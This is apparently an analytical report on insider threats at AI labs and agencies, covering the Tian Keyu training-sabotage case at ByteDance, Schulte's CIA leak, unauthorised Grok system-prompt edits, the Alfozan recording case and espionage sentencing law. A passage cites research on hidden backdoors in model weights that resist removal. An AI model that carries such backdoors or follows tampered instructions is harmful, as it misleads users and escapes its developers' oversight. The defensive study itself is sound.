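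Tian said that another intern, who arrived in 2024, had taken over colleagues' computing resources and stopped their programs. He said people complained to the team leader but nothing changed. Tian had GPT write a program, which he used to freeze or stop the other intern's work so that everyone else could use the chips. He called this "simple justice" but admitted it was wrong. When the interviewer asked whether the other intern had been doing much the same thing, Tian said no, because that intern had administrator rights and was more open about it.

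The former colleagues say Tian's project needed many GPUs. In their account, he first attacked LlamaGen, a small project led by an intern, and then turned to a video-generation project called Goku between May and July, as ByteDance began giving it more GPUs. If the dates are right, rivalry over GPUs explains the attack on Goku better than a wish to defend timid colleagues does. It explains the attack on LlamaGen less well, since that project used no more than 100 GPUs and disrupting it would have freed very few.

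凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three signatories of the statement and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. They were therefore in a position to know, but they were also the alleged victims, and no court is known to have accepted their allegations.

Scarce computing power appears in all three accounts. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, Tian told Bloomberg that he wanted to free some of it for other researchers. His exact motive is less clear because it depends on which account is true. By his own account he was avenging others, and by ByteDance's he had a grievance of his own. By his former colleagues' account, he may have had no grievance and simply wanted his project to win.

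### How much harm did he do?

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern, after posts about the dismissal spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). According to the rumours, 8,000 GPUs were affected and losses exceeded $10 million. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*). It said Tian had "maliciously interfered" with a research project but had not affected its commercial products or its large models (statement quoted in Futurism).

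The former colleagues give a more serious account, in which Goku's training stopped every day or two at first and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it round the clock. The former colleagues allege that Tian made the interference look like random software or hardware faults. He was in the group chat where they discussed the failures, and they allege that he changed his methods according to what they were checking.

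Much of the harm would then have been wasted time, which a count of damaged chips leaves out. That could explain how ByteDance might honestly call the harm limited while the people who hunted for the fault remember it as a disaster. But 凤凰网科技 describes Goku as strategically important to ByteDance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no large model suffered. ByteDance had a reason to reassure customers and investors in October 2024, but a month later it was suing and had a reason to stress the harm.

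### The lawsuit and the prize

The former colleagues say they caught Tian by chance. On 30 July 2024 one of them found altered code on a machine, and the records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training.

In November ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that demanding so much from an intern is unusual.

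The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract but rejected the rest of its damages claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. Tian said the award was fair and equalled his pay for three years plus some of the company's legal costs, though some reports say he lost his pay in addition to the award. The judgment is not public, so it is unclear which account of the sabotage the court believed.

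Within days of the first reports of the lawsuit, Tian won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. His paper described a way to generate an image by starting with a coarse version and predicting finer ones. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that he was the first of five authors and that ByteDance's commercial technology department published the work with Peking University. The prize makes it harder to see him as an overlooked talent, but it came months after the sabotage, so it isn't evidence of how valued he felt when he did it.

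Tian stayed in AI after his dismissal and a lawsuit, though they may have hurt his prospects. By October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up that investors valued at $200 million. He said the attention had been good for the business.

A second Chinese case shows that the damage can be a misleading guide to the motive. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training data, and halted its AI research. Prosecutors found that he had wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), although the deletion looked like revenge. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Tian, whose motive was closer to a grudge by most accounts, has faced only a civil suit.

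### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

At the CIA, Joshua Schulte wrote software for breaking into phones and computers. In 2015 he fell out with a programmer in the same group. Schulte reported that the man had threatened to kill him, and in 2016 he asked a Virginia court for a protective order. Managers moved both men to new posts, which Schulte took as punishment for complaining.

Because of the move, Schulte lost his administrator rights over software he had worked on. He restored them himself, and managers warned him in writing never to do so again. They also tried to remove his remaining privileges but missed some. According to prosecutors, in April 2016 he used those privileges to copy a backup of the group's entire archive, deleted the records of his actions and sent the files to WikiLeaks.

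Schulte resigned that November. On his last day he emailed the agency's inspector general to complain that managers had ignored his warnings about poor security. The warnings may have been sincere, but if the prosecution was right, the email also gave him a way to blame others for a theft he had already committed.

WikiLeaks began publishing the files on 7 March 2017. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The files exposed how the tools worked, so targets could defend themselves and the CIA had to abandon or rebuild them. Prosecutors called it the largest data breach in the agency's history. The CIA knew so little about what was taken that its internal review put the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The review also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that nobody monitored what users did on the network.

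Schulte denied being the source. He said that many others had access and that the agency had made him a scapegoat. The jury at his first trial, in 2020, could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022, at a trial where he represented himself. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, most of it for the leak and the rest for possessing images of child sexual abuse. Furman said that "anger, spite and perceived grievance" had motivated Schulte, and rejected the idea that he had acted altruistically.

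That finding matters because WikiLeaks presented its source as wanting a public debate about cyberweapons, which would suggest that Schulte's motive was ideology. His quarrel is much better documented than any such belief, and he committed the theft within weeks of losing that dispute.

### Charney's theory of personal failure

In 2010, Charney proposed that people decide to spy because of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". This could explain spying out of either greed or revenge. In his account, spying is a way to feel powerful or valued again, and money can provide that feeling, as it did for Aldrich Ames.

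Charney divides a spy's life into ten stages, which begin with experiences that make the person sensitive to failure. Pressures then build until they become unbearable, and spying seems to offer a way out. It brings relief at first, but later the spy has regrets, feels trapped and comes to depend on his handler, the officer who runs him. Charney thinks some spies would give themselves up at certain stages if they had an incentive.

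The theory rests on long conversations with three convicted spies, too few to establish a rule. They were Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts of the FBI, and Brian Regan, a former Air Force intelligence analyst. Charney worked with their defence teams, so they had reason to trust him and may have spoken more freely than they would have to an investigator. They also had reason to describe themselves as wounded rather than greedy.

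The words "as privately defined" allow for a successful person who secretly feels like a failure, which is realistic. But they also make the theory almost impossible to disprove, because anyone who betrays an employer can be found to have failed by some private standard.

Schulte fits the first part of the theory fairly well. He lost a dispute, his position and control of his own software within a few months. The later stages fit him less well, because he had no handler to depend on and showed little public sign of regret. He used a smuggled phone in jail to try to leak more.

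Tian's published research suggests that he was successful, but his former colleagues allege that the image model he showed the team was secretly someone else's open-source model, and that his own was performing far worse than he claimed. If so, he may have been hiding a failure while he disrupted other people's work. Tian had not responded to the allegation when 凤凰网科技 reported it.

### Shaw and Sellers's critical path

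In a 2015 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described a "critical path" that many insiders follow before they commit a hostile act. It starts with a predisposition, such as poor social skills or a history of breaking rules. A stressful event follows, perhaps a divorce or a demotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the employer ignores the behaviour or handles it badly.

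Their approach avoids a weakness that the psychologist Carson Eoyang identified in 1994. In Charney and Irvin's summary, Eoyang argued that screening for personality alone will reject some people who would never have spied and pass others who will. Controls on the situation also fail, because an employer tends to exempt the people it trusts. A model that combines the two should do better than either alone.

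The path draws on detailed studies of people who had already offended, including a 2005 study for PERSEREC in which Shaw and Lynn Fischer examined ten attacks by computer staff. Researchers who know how a case ended can easily find warnings in it, and these studies, like the espionage records, lack a comparison group. The path is therefore useful for deciding what to look into, but not for predicting who will act.

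| Step | Schulte | Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Frequent quarrels with colleagues | None on public record |
| Stress | The feud, the move and the loss of access | A dispute over computing power, in differing versions |
| Worrying behaviour | Restored his own access after managers removed it | None that colleagues recognised at the time |
| Employer's response | A written warning, but incomplete removal of access | No action on complaints, by his own account |
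| Act | Copied and leaked the archive | Interfered with training |

Schulte fits almost every step of the path. His managers knew most of the facts before the theft, yet the CIA failed to lock him out despite very clear warnings. Tian fits only half of the path. His colleagues trusted him enough to include him in the search for the fault, so a company that waited for worrying behaviour would have acted too late to prevent the damage.

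### Grievances at AI developers

Work at an AI developer produces many of the stresses that Shaw and Sellers describe. The most obvious is competition for computing power. A company never has enough GPUs for every experiment, so projects compete for them, and researchers can see who won. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He then joined Anthropic. Most people with such a grievance probably argue, put up with it or leave, as he did.

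Disputes over credit can be just as bitter. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, but only a few become known for it. Companies also publish less of their research than they used to, so a researcher may have no paper to prove what he did. Tian's prize was worth so much to him because his name came first on it. He said his first thought was that it might at least help him find a job.

Pay gaps add to this. ByteDance's new recruit Guo Daya could earn an average of 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his share options, according to unnamed sources cited in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). If Tian's account of the court's award is right, his internship paid less than 170,000 yuan a year, so Guo could earn about 600 times as much. Interns are expected to earn less than star researchers, and Tian has not complained about pay,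 but an intern and a star researcher could plausibly work on the same models and machines.

Dismissal is the moment that needs the most care. Shaw and Sellers list summary dismissal among the responses that can make an insider more dangerous, but an employer that gives notice leaves an angry person with access for weeks. A company can address both concerns by withdrawing access at once while still explaining its decision, paying the person properly and hearing an appeal. Withdrawing only part of the access, as the CIA did, is too risky.

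Managers can also deal with complaints before they become grudges. If Tian's team leader did hear that an intern was shutting down other people's programs, investigating would have taken little effort. But some resentment will remain however fairly the company behaves, because no manager can give every project the GPUs it wants. So a developer also needs controls that work on people who seem content, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to shared training code.

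### The unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI twice reported in 2025 that an employee had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. These instructions, known as a system prompt, are a text that the model receives before each conversation. Editing them requires no access to the training data or the weights.

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a recent recruit from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it. In May Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had altered the prompt at about 3.15am California time and bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop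 staff from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Neither change has an established motive. Babuschkin's account of the first suggests that a new employee thought he was helping, which would be closer to ingratiation than revenge. xAI did not name the person who made the second change or give a reason for it. That person may have believed the claims, wanted to please someone, meant to embarrass the company or thought it was funny. They may have chosen the early hour to avoid notice, but engineers often work late.

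Both changes came to light quickly because anyone could see Grok's answers, and xAI could undo them by editing text. Tampering with the weights would be much harder to fix. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that spent several years looking for hidden backdoors in models. It regards removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, and reports that models can also pick up similar weaknesses by accident from misleading patterns in their training data. An investigator who finds such a flaw may therefore have to establish that someone put it there before looking for an employee with a grudge.

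## Possible motives in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden behind a conference-room television. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked for the company, of hiding it there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have named two possible motives without choosing between them, and the defence suggests a third. The case therefore tests whether MICE is useful while the evidence is still in dispute.

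### From the conference room to the courtroom

Alfozan, who is 35, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) summarises an FBI agent's affidavit. In mid-August 2026 Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company met outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design an audio recorder, asking for encryption, live listening, recording triggered by speech, and a second and third unit. The complaint does not charge his wife.

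Staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, and OpenAI believes it had been there since about 28 September. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, where the company's leaders met with one another and with government officials and business partners. Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September.

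By 5 October there was also a camera inside the room, and that day it filmed him looking behind the television. Security staff found a second circuit board in a bag he had left in a printer room and removed the board. After collecting the bag, he sent the company a list of stolen items that included cash, headphones and sunglasses but no circuit board.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. On 19 October Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, refused him bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors reminded Tse of Alzabarah's flight in the Twitter case.

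The indictment followed on 27 October. It charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026).

On 24 November Tse changed his mind and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must also wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. The next day, prosecutors asked a federal judge to send him back to jail, and the hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

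### What prosecutors say they found

OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files, so in October nobody knew whether it had captured a conversation. Prosecutors described the contents of Alfozan's own devices in a court filing on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI that September. Some had AI-generated transcripts. Prosecutors say he had sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their content and apparently uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like a confidential term sheet (an outline of a deal) for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

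Prosecutor Nick Parker said the next day that there were 540 recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that they total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

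The recorder that staff found cannot have made all of these recordings. If someone placed it around 28 September, it was in the room for at most 72 hours. Either someone had placed a recorder there earlier in the month, or many of the recordings were made somewhere else. Only dozens of the 540 are known to be of OpenAI meetings, so several hundred may have nothing to do with the company.

Prosecutors also say that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried several times to recruit him for an AI programme in Saudi Arabia. They say that in August and September 2026 he was in touch with people from the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. He had also asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

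His lawyers reply that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government", and that he gave investigators access to his phone. In arguing for bail, they portray him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. He has not admitted the offence.

### Weighing facts that fit more than one motive

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a Saudi engineer secretly working for his government would have a 90% chance of being in touch with Saudi officials, and one who moved in the same circles but wasn't working for it would have a 60% chance. Contact with officials would then multiply the odds that such an engineer is a spy by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) should move to 1.5 to 4 (about 27%).

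A message in which an official asked what OpenAI had discussed in a particular meeting would be much stronger evidence. If a spy had a 30% chance of leaving such a message and anyone else had a 1% chance, finding one would raise the odds of spying thirtyfold, taking the probability from 20% to about 88%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one request can be stronger evidence than a long list of contacts. Prosecutors have not reported finding such a request.

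The contacts also overlap, because a person who knows a minister is more likely to know a royal. Treating the minister, the ministry's staff and the royal as three separate clues, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise the estimate from 20% to about 46%, when the true figure might be little more than 27%.

### Money

In October prosecutors wrote that Alfozan may have wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects". The term sheet and recordings of partnership talks would suit that purpose, since someone who learns of a deal early can invest, pitch a company or prepare for a job interview. He also had a role in venture capital, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. Prosecutors suggested in court that returning to Saudi Arabia could be lucrative for him.

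He does not appear to have been short of money. In October he offered $1 million of assets as security for his release, so greed or ambition would explain the recordings better than financial need.

His unvested shares complicate the financial explanation. When the royal pressed him about leaving OpenAI, he reportedly said he would not leave until his stock vested. *‘Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over’* (2026), a partisan account published by Freedom Bunker, says CBS reported the remark. If he did say this, he valued the shares enough to turn down a powerful recruiter, yet anyone caught bugging the executives' room would expect to lose them. He may have thought he would not be caught, or the recordings may have been worth more to him than the shares. Knowing the size of his unvested holding would help show which is more likely.

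The remark also shows that using unvested shares as a bond has a drawback, because it keeps people at the company who would rather work elsewhere. An engineer who is leaning toward accepting another offer stays, with his badge and access, until the next vesting date.

Prosecutors have not said publicly that anyone paid Alfozan for a recording, or that he traded on one. His bank and brokerage records could largely settle whether either happened. Dropbox's logs could help show whether he shared the files. The uploads may have been ordinary backups, but if he sent a link to an investor or a future employer, that would be hard to explain innocently.

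### Ideology

The other purpose prosecutors named was to aid a foreign government, which would fall under what Herbig calls divided loyalties. Their evidence includes a May 2026 message from the royal that read, "Saudi needs you more then the U.S.!" Alfozan replied "100", which usually means full agreement.

His searches are better evidence than his reply, because it is easy to agree with a flattering message. Besides asking Codex about the ministry and Humain, he reportedly opened an internal folder labelled "Saudi Gov Docs" and looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September. These searches show a particular interest in OpenAI's dealings with his country. But he was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and that month he hosted a round table in San Francisco that the minister attended. He may have been preparing for a conversation with his guests, or hoping for a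 job with them.

The recorded meeting with a foreign government could matter a good deal, depending on which government it was. If the visitors were Saudi, they already knew what OpenAI had told them, so the valuable part of the recording for the Saudi government would be whatever OpenAI's staff said before the visitors arrived or after they left.

According to Freedom Bunker, the filing does not allege that the royal told Alfozan to plant a recorder or steal anything. Alfozan has been a permanent US resident since September 2020 and had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November. His first lawyer, William Pernik, cited the interview as evidence that he meant to come back from Riyadh. Someone planning to leave for good had little reason to apply for citizenship, though becoming a citizen would not have proved his loyalty, as Abouammo's case shows.

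After Alfozan's arrest, his wife and infant son left the country on 10 October with business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, prosecutors allege, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which Tse called "problematic". This help shows that influential Saudis cared what happened to him, which is directly relevant to whether he would flee. It is weaker evidence of why he made any recordings, because governments often help their citizens abroad and a well-connected family can find people to help in an emergency.

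To establish this motive, investigators would need a message asking him for information about OpenAI, or proof that a Saudi contact received a recording. If he transcribed only the meetings about Saudi Arabia, loyalty would become more likely, but so would a wish to impress a future Saudi employer. Money and loyalty could both lead to the same job in Riyadh, and prosecutors allowed for this by adding "or both" after the two motives they named.

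### Coercion

Nobody has alleged that a government threatened Alfozan. The royal who was recruiting him repeatedly pressed him to say when he would leave OpenAI, but this persistence was not a threat.

His wife and son left after the last of the alleged recordings, so their departure cannot explain a decision to make them. They are now within reach of the Saudi state, which might give it leverage over him. That could affect what he is willing to say at trial, but this is speculation.

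Coercion would help the defence, since a judge would probably treat a man who was threatened more leniently than one who acted for money. His lawyers have instead argued that he acted out of curiosity. This is only weak evidence that there was no threat, because a person whose family is in danger may not dare to mention it. To establish coercion, investigators would need to find a message threatening harm if he refused, or learn that an official controlled something his relatives needed, as may have been true of Alzabarah's father.

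### Ego

An overly curious tinkerer's motive would be ego, in Levchenko's sense. The physical evidence gives some support to this explanation. The recorder was a hobbyist's circuit board, its builder apparently learned how to make it from a chatbot, and the prompts read like the notes of someone who enjoyed adding features. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but an intelligence service could surely have supplied something better than a board wrapped in toilet paper. This is only weak evidence against a foreign employer, which might prefer its source to use parts that anyone can buy.

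Encryption and concealment do not help to distinguish between the motives, because anyone who bugs a room wants to avoid discovery. The archive is a bigger problem for the defence. Someone testing a gadget could have stopped after one or two recordings. If prosecutors are right, Alfozan kept dozens and named them according to what people said, so he was interested in the conversations as well as the electronics. However, software can now transcribe and label a recording in seconds, so a tidy archive is weaker evidence of a serious purpose than it once was.

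Ego could also mean a wish for recognition. The Saudi press had praised Alfozan as a technology pioneer, and he was a regular presence in circles linking Silicon Valley and the kingdom. Someone in that position might want to seem closer to OpenAI's leaders than he was. A person trying to impress others would be expected to repeat what he heard in the room, but there is no public evidence that Alfozan did. There is also no sign that he had a grievance like Schulte's at the CIA.

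The several hundred recordings that have not been linked to OpenAI may be the best test of the defence's account of Alfozan as a tinkerer. If they include lectures, dinners and his own home, he would look like someone who recorded compulsively and did the same at work. The account would be much harder to believe if nearly all of them came from rooms he had no right to enter.

### Why officials spoke of national security

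The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest in terms that went well beyond the charge. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". FBI Director Kash Patel said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology" and called protecting such work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. US Attorney Craig Missakian of San Francisco referred to people who "seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint".

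The complaint contained one count under the Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that Alfozan used a device to intercept conversations, or tried to. They do not have to prove a motive, a foreign beneficiary or a trade secret. Economic espionage would require proof of intent, and the espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed on that point.

One reason for the gap is that Alfozan had a ticket to fly to Riyadh three days after his arrest, so the FBI had to act on what it could already prove. Prosecutors warned in October that the investigation "may result in additional serious charges". Another reason is that government officials met OpenAI's leaders in that room, and a recording of them could damage national security even if a bored engineer made it for fun. Politics may also have played a part, since Clayton used his statement to praise President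 Trump for creating the Super Intelligence Force.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). That does not rule out the loss of algorithmic secrets, which recorded conversations about research could contain.

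According to The Times of Israel, prosecutors conceded in the week before Tse ordered Alfozan's release that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. On 24 November Parker told Tse that "the defendant had trade-secret material on his computer". The two statements are compatible, because investigators were still going through his files and possessing a secret does not by itself prove theft. But Parker's statement makes a trade-secret charge easier to imagine than it was in October.

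Tse was still not convinced that this justified keeping Alfozan in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, had raised a similar concern at a hearing earlier that month.

### How an early motive can mislead

If OpenAI had assumed from the start that it was dealing with a Saudi spy, it might have focused on messages to Riyadh and on employees with ties to the Middle East. It would have learned little about how anyone could have bugged the room. The room had no camera when the recorder went in. An engineer could apparently learn from the company's own AI agent where executives met outsiders, and could spend hours nearby without anyone asking why. An engineer who wanted to sell the recordings, or was merely nosy, could have used the same weaknesses. But a company that accepted the tinkerer story too soon might never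 check who else could open the Dropbox files.

An assumed motive can affect a defendant long before a jury hears the case. Alfozan spent more than six weeks in jail on a charge with a five-year maximum, while officials described the case as a matter of national security. Tse cited flight risk in refusing bail, and prosecutors argue that this risk has not changed, because Alfozan has the same resources and connections in Saudi Arabia whatever he wanted from the recordings. That is a reasonable point, but a defendant who expects an espionage charge also has more reason to flee, so the strength of the spy theory was bound to influence the decision.

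Headlines can lead the public to assume a motive that nobody has proved. Prosecutors said that Alfozan communicated with people "affiliated with the Saudi government". The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) applied that affiliation to Alfozan himself, although the article described the allegation correctly. The headline of Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* could mislead readers in the other direction because it omits "right now" from Tse's remark. Tse was deciding whether to keep Alfozan in jail on the existing charge, and the investigation was still open.

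## Whether prosecution can deter an insider when the asset is transformative

Prosecutors have so far charged Abdulrahman Alfozan only with intercepting conversations at OpenAI. If they find that he stole trade secrets, they could add charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against taking a company's secrets. Congress wrote the Act with ordinary commercial secrets in mind, and it may deter less well when the asset is transformative, meaning that its holder could change the balance of power between companies or states.

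### What the Economic Espionage Act punishes

President Clinton signed the Act in October 1996. According to Fang and Li's *Red Scare?* (2021), American policymakers were then most worried about France, whose secret service chief had been blunt about wanting American economic secrets. The Act created two crimes. The maximum penalties below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

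| | Trade-secret theft | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief means to benefit | Anyone except the owner, economically | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the loss or gain | $5 million, or twice the loss or gain |

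Both crimes cover copying, downloading or sending a secret, and knowingly receiving a stolen one. The ban on economic espionage also covers attempts (University of Iowa, *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage*), so prosecutors can act before a transfer succeeds.

The law on trade-secret theft is easier to apply to a thief who wants money than to some other insiders, because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to use the secret for somebody else's economic benefit. An employee who posted model weights online because he believed AI should be open to all could argue that he had no such intention, although a jury might not believe him. An angry employee who only wanted to wreck a training run would have a stronger argument.

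Since 2013 the maximum fine for an organisation that commits economic espionage has depended on the value of the stolen secret. According to GovInfo, the limit is the greater of $10 million and three times the secret's value to the organisation, including the research costs it avoided. The maximum prison term does not depend on value, so someone who steals a frontier model faces the same maximum for each count as someone who steals a paint formula.

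### How sentences depend on financial loss

Judges usually sentence well below the maximum. They begin with the federal sentencing guidelines, which give each offence a numerical level that corresponds to a range of months in prison. Judges must consult the range but may depart from it. According to JD Supra, the level for trade secret theft depends largely on the value of the lost property. It rises by two if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. If the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, it rises by four and cannot be lower than 14, a level that carries a range of 15 to 21 months for a first offender.

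The table shows how loss alone affects a first offender convicted of trade-secret theft, using the thresholds that applied until autumn 2026.

| Loss | Levels added to a base of 6 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–6 months |
| More than $550,000 | 14 | 33–41 months |
| More than $9.5 million | 20 | 63–78 months |
| More than $550 million | 30 | 188–235 months |

The last range is above the ten-year maximum for one count, so a judge could reach it only by adding up sentences for several.

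A thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original, which makes the loss hard to measure. Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and Tao Li pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its secrets. Prosecutors put the loss at more than $550 million and the defence put it at nothing, according to vLex's *United States v. Xue*. Those figures fall in the top and bottom rows of the loss table in the federal sentencing guidelines. Everyone agreed that the company had not lost money. The guidelines also count losses a thief intended, but the trial judge found no proof that the defendants intended to harm the company financially. The appeals court agreed, according to its opinion on FindLaw.

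Other courts have been more willing to find an intended loss. In the case of a Dr Shi, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's use of market share to estimate it, but reduced the figure to $1.05 million. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* reports that several appeals courts have yet to rule on how to calculate intended loss, and that judges have wide discretion regardless.

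An AI developer whose weights were copied could still sell access to its model the next day. It might cite the cost of training the model, but a defendant who gave the weights to a foreign laboratory out of conviction could answer that he never intended the company to lose money. Lifhits (2024) argues that the sentencing guidelines are flawed in relying on financial loss, which is difficult to determine and does not measure the harm to national security. Linwei Ding's lawyers relied on the lack of a proven loss, and he received a sentence of just under a year. If his espionage convictions had stood, the minimum offense level of 14 would have put the bottom of his sentencing range at 15 months.

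In April 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission voted to raise the loss thresholds in line with inflation, for the first time in more than a decade. The law firm Steptoe (2026) expected lower sentences in many financial cases once the change took effect on 1 November, unless Congress intervened. An earlier version would have cut the offense level by two for 37% of people sentenced under the guideline in 2024, according to the Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026). By contrast, Congress may amend the language that has made economic espionage so difficult to prove, Ritti (2026) reports in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*.

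### How often prosecutors win, and what sentences follow

Fang and Li collected 253 cases under the Act from November 1996 to June 2021, with 419 defendants, 35 of them companies. Prosecutors charged 393 of the defendants with trade-secret theft and only 49 with economic espionage (some faced both charges). By the end of the period, courts had closed the cases of 314 defendants. Of these, 207 had pleaded guilty to at least one charge and 38 had been convicted at trial, for a conviction rate of 78%. The rate for charges under the Act itself was lower, at roughly 60%.

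Many of those convicted did not go to prison: 22% of defendants with Chinese names received only probation, compared with 46% of other defendants. These percentages may overstate how often people received only probation, because any companies among the defendants could not go to prison. Prison sentences averaged 37.1 months for defendants with Chinese names and 24.7 months for the others. Time served can be shorter than the sentence imposed, because federal prisoners with more than a year to serve can earn up to 54 days a year off for good behaviour.

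Individual cases vary widely:

- Peter Kisang Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom before joining a Chinese start-up, received eight months (Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*).
- Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars from Google, received 18 months and had to pay more than $850,000 in fines and restitution (Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.
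- An engineer named Gong, whose thefts prosecutors linked to China's military, received nearly four years. The Justice Department quotes him as having written that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for its talent programmes.

Gong's remark is a reminder that some people see the danger and go ahead.

A thief's chance of conviction is lower than the 78% conviction rate, because the employer must first notice the theft and report it, and prosecutors must then take the case. In an invented example where employers notice half of all thefts and report half of those, and prosecutors charge half of the people reported, the chance of conviction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.78, or about 10%. Prosecutions are rare compared with the roughly 1,500 civil cases that companies filed in 2025. TRAC, which collects data on federal enforcement, had counted only six prosecutions for trade-secret theft in the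 2026 fiscal year by August, with about two months left.

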